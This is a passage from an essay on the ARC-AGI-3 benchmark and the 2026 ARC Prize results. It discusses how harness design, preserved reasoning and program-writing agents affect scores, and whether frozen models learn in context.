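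OpenAI was judging its own model, and different settings for different companies make comparisons harder. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet raised this problem himself, but considered different settings acceptable if companies clearly report them and the cost. ARC Prize now lists two kinds of result, which its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep, while a Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations.

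In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for that model with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter, both on the semi-private games. The gap between the two harnesses has appeared in models from more than one company. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the figures for the two newest models here:

| Model | Notes or brief records only | Reasoning kept and history compacted |
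|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

GPT-6 Astra's results at different levels of reasoning effort help explain the gap. With the Standard harness, its score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum. With the adapter, it scored above 98% at both. A model that has lost its earlier reasoning can partly compensate by reasoning more on each move, but it doesn't need to if that reasoning is still in its context. The best run also cost less with the adapter, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the Standard harness.

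With the adapter, re-reading stored reasoning was evidently worth the extra computation. This is a practical point in favour of context, although GPT-6 Astra could finish these games in relatively few moves. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

### Writing the game as a program

Some researchers got even better results from existing models by building harnesses for the games. Zeng and colleagues' harness, Schema, has the model write a game's rules as a program. The harness checks the program against everything that has happened in the game so far, and the model runs the program to plan its moves.

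Suppose a player moves right and a red block two cells away moves left. The model might write a program in which the block always moves in the opposite direction to the player. If the player then moves up and the block stays still, the prediction was wrong and the model has to revise the program, perhaps so that the rule applies only to sideways moves. Once the program fits the history, the model can test a hundred plans in it without taking any actions in the game. The program also does the step-by-step calculation outside the network, so the calculation isn't limited by the network's serial depth.

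Schema scored 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95% with GPT-5.6 Sol, without changing any weights. These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers reran any game that scored below 80% with a stronger model or at a higher reasoning setting, then kept the better score. Anyone designing a harness also had access to the public games.

*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1% on the same 25 games with a more general system. The agent has to state a prediction with every batch of actions, so each batch also serves as an experiment, and a memory keeps its findings for later use. NVIDIA (2026) says another of its systems, AVO, raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%.

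GPT-6 Astra seems to do something similar without being told to. ARC Prize found that it described games as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. Researchers had built this technique into harnesses in July, and by September a newly trained model was using it.

### The results of December 4

ARC Prize announced the results of its 2026 contest on December 4. According to Faisal, Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won the ARC-AGI-2 track with 91.25% on the private puzzles; the previous year's winner scored 24.03%. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%. Outside the contest, ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100% on ARC-AGI-3, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%.

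Whether any of these systems changed its weights during the test matters for the dispute. GPT-6.2 Astra almost certainly didn't. The adapter preserves reasoning and summaries, and neither involves a gradient step. Outsiders can't read the preserved reasoning, but OpenAI describes it as messages in the conversation history, which makes it context.

The two contest winners are harder to classify. Faisal credits the year's progress to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation", but "test-time adaptation" could mean either training on each puzzle or learning from context. Tufa Labs won an earlier prize for the best entry at the end of June with a system called The Duck. ARC Prize describes it as a local 27-billion-weight Qwen model that writes code and drops old messages, but the team may have changed its method by December. The winning code is open source, so anyone can check both entries.

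Faisal also reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won first place in the contest's paper track for giving a model a complete record of what it had seen and done, which it could search with code. The model then doesn't have to attend to its whole history at every token. This weakens Branwen's point about distant memories, since the model can find a success from millions of tokens ago if it recognises that the success is relevant.

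### An entry that learned only through context

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes entries that scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 on the contest's public leaderboards without training any weights on the test games. The winners' scores come from the private leaderboards, so a difference of a few points between those scores and these means little.

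For ARC-AGI-2, several agents independently write and test programs that turn the first grid of a pair into the second. Another agent then inspects their solutions and revises the answers.

For ARC-AGI-3, each agent learns through its context and a set of files:

1. It forms a hypothesis about the game's rules and tests it with a short batch of actions.
2. It records the result in its files. These hold confirmed rules, hypotheses it has ruled out, and scripts it can use again.
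3. When its context fills up, it continues in a new one and keeps the files.

Recording which ideas turned out to be false is useful because an agent with a fresh context might otherwise use actions testing them again. These notes are a more disciplined version of the notes file in the `schema` example, and the agent can run some of them as code.

Much of Frieder's work went into fitting a strong model onto the permitted hardware. The model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, has 176 billion weights. At 16 bits each, they would take 352 gigabytes, but the four L4 graphics chips for ARC-AGI-2 have 96 gigabytes in total. Frieder removed some of the network's parts and stored most of what remained at three bits per weight, then trained the smaller version to match the original. The system also saves the attention history between an agent's tool calls, so the model doesn't have to reprocess its whole context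 each time.

### Weights trained before the test

One of the selected entries in each track used weights that Frieder had trained with reinforcement learning, so his system doesn't rely on context alone. For this training, the system records every token its agents produce during practice, along with the probability the model gave it. The probabilities matter because the model changes during training while the records stay the same. If the old model had a 20% chance of choosing the recorded action and the new one has a 40% chance, training can count that record twice as heavily to correct for the difference.

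On ARC-AGI-2, the system loads these weights at the start, but on ARC-AGI-3 it swaps them in six hours into a nine-hour run. Nothing the agents learned from the test games affects the new weights, so the system still learns each game with frozen weights, first with one set and then with another.

Reinforcement learning can teach an agent how to investigate a game without teaching it the rules of any game in the test. The agent might learn to try each action once, or to change one thing at a time. These habits make its context more useful. Frieder concludes that no single component explains the result, so the trained weights explain only part of it.

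The commercial models fit the same pattern. With the organisers' own harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private set and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. Most of that rise probably came from the new weights. Companies may also have trained their later models on games like these, which would raise the same doubt about these scores as about Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2.

### How much this changes the lesson from ARC

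Frieder's ARC-AGI-2 entry shows that a system on modest hardware does not have to train on each puzzle during the test. The best contest entries in 2024 and 2025 did, so it was reasonable to conclude that such training was necessary. His entry also ran for 12 hours on four graphics chips, and it scored far above NVARC without that training.

Frieder's result doesn't show that training on each puzzle was a mistake. Frieder started with a much larger and newer model than the earlier teams, and small frozen models may still be as weak as Cole and Osman found them. The result also doesn't compare a strong model with and without weight updates, which was the comparison missing in 2025. Updates could raise the score more on ARC-AGI-3, where Frieder's system missed a quarter of the available score, than on ARC-AGI-2.

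The 2026 results count more strongly against Chollet's original objection that a frozen model learns nothing while it works. GPT-6 Astra learned new games in fewer actions than most people need, which is the kind of efficiency he built ARC to measure. As for Branwen's examples, ARC no longer separates frozen models from people, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has finished Pokémon FireRed. Pokémon is an old game with many published guides, so ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence.

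### Longer and less tidy work

ARC-AGI-3 counts actions but not thinking, and the game pauses between moves, so an agent can reason for as long as it likes. This suits frozen models, which do much of their learning by writing. A nurse or a trader has to act while events continue, and can't stop to test many plans.

The games' rules also fit in a short program, and an agent that has the right program can plan by search. Having the rules and searching wouldn't be enough for chess, where no search can follow most positions to the end, so success at ARC-AGI-3 is compatible with Nesov's claim about deep skills. Such success also doesn't answer Byrnes, because the games, like the earlier puzzles, use only basic ideas. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, and Faisal says it will include tasks that require creating new ideas.

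Each game is also separate from the others, so an agent can discard what it learned about one before starting the next. By contrast, an engineer's notes after eight months in a real job would include outdated rules, half-understood failures and facts about dozens of colleagues, and an agent doing that job would have to know which of them mattered on a given day. *EdgeBench* is closer to a real job, with messy tasks and feedback from a judge, but its longest runs lasted 72 hours, about a twentieth of the working time in those eight months.
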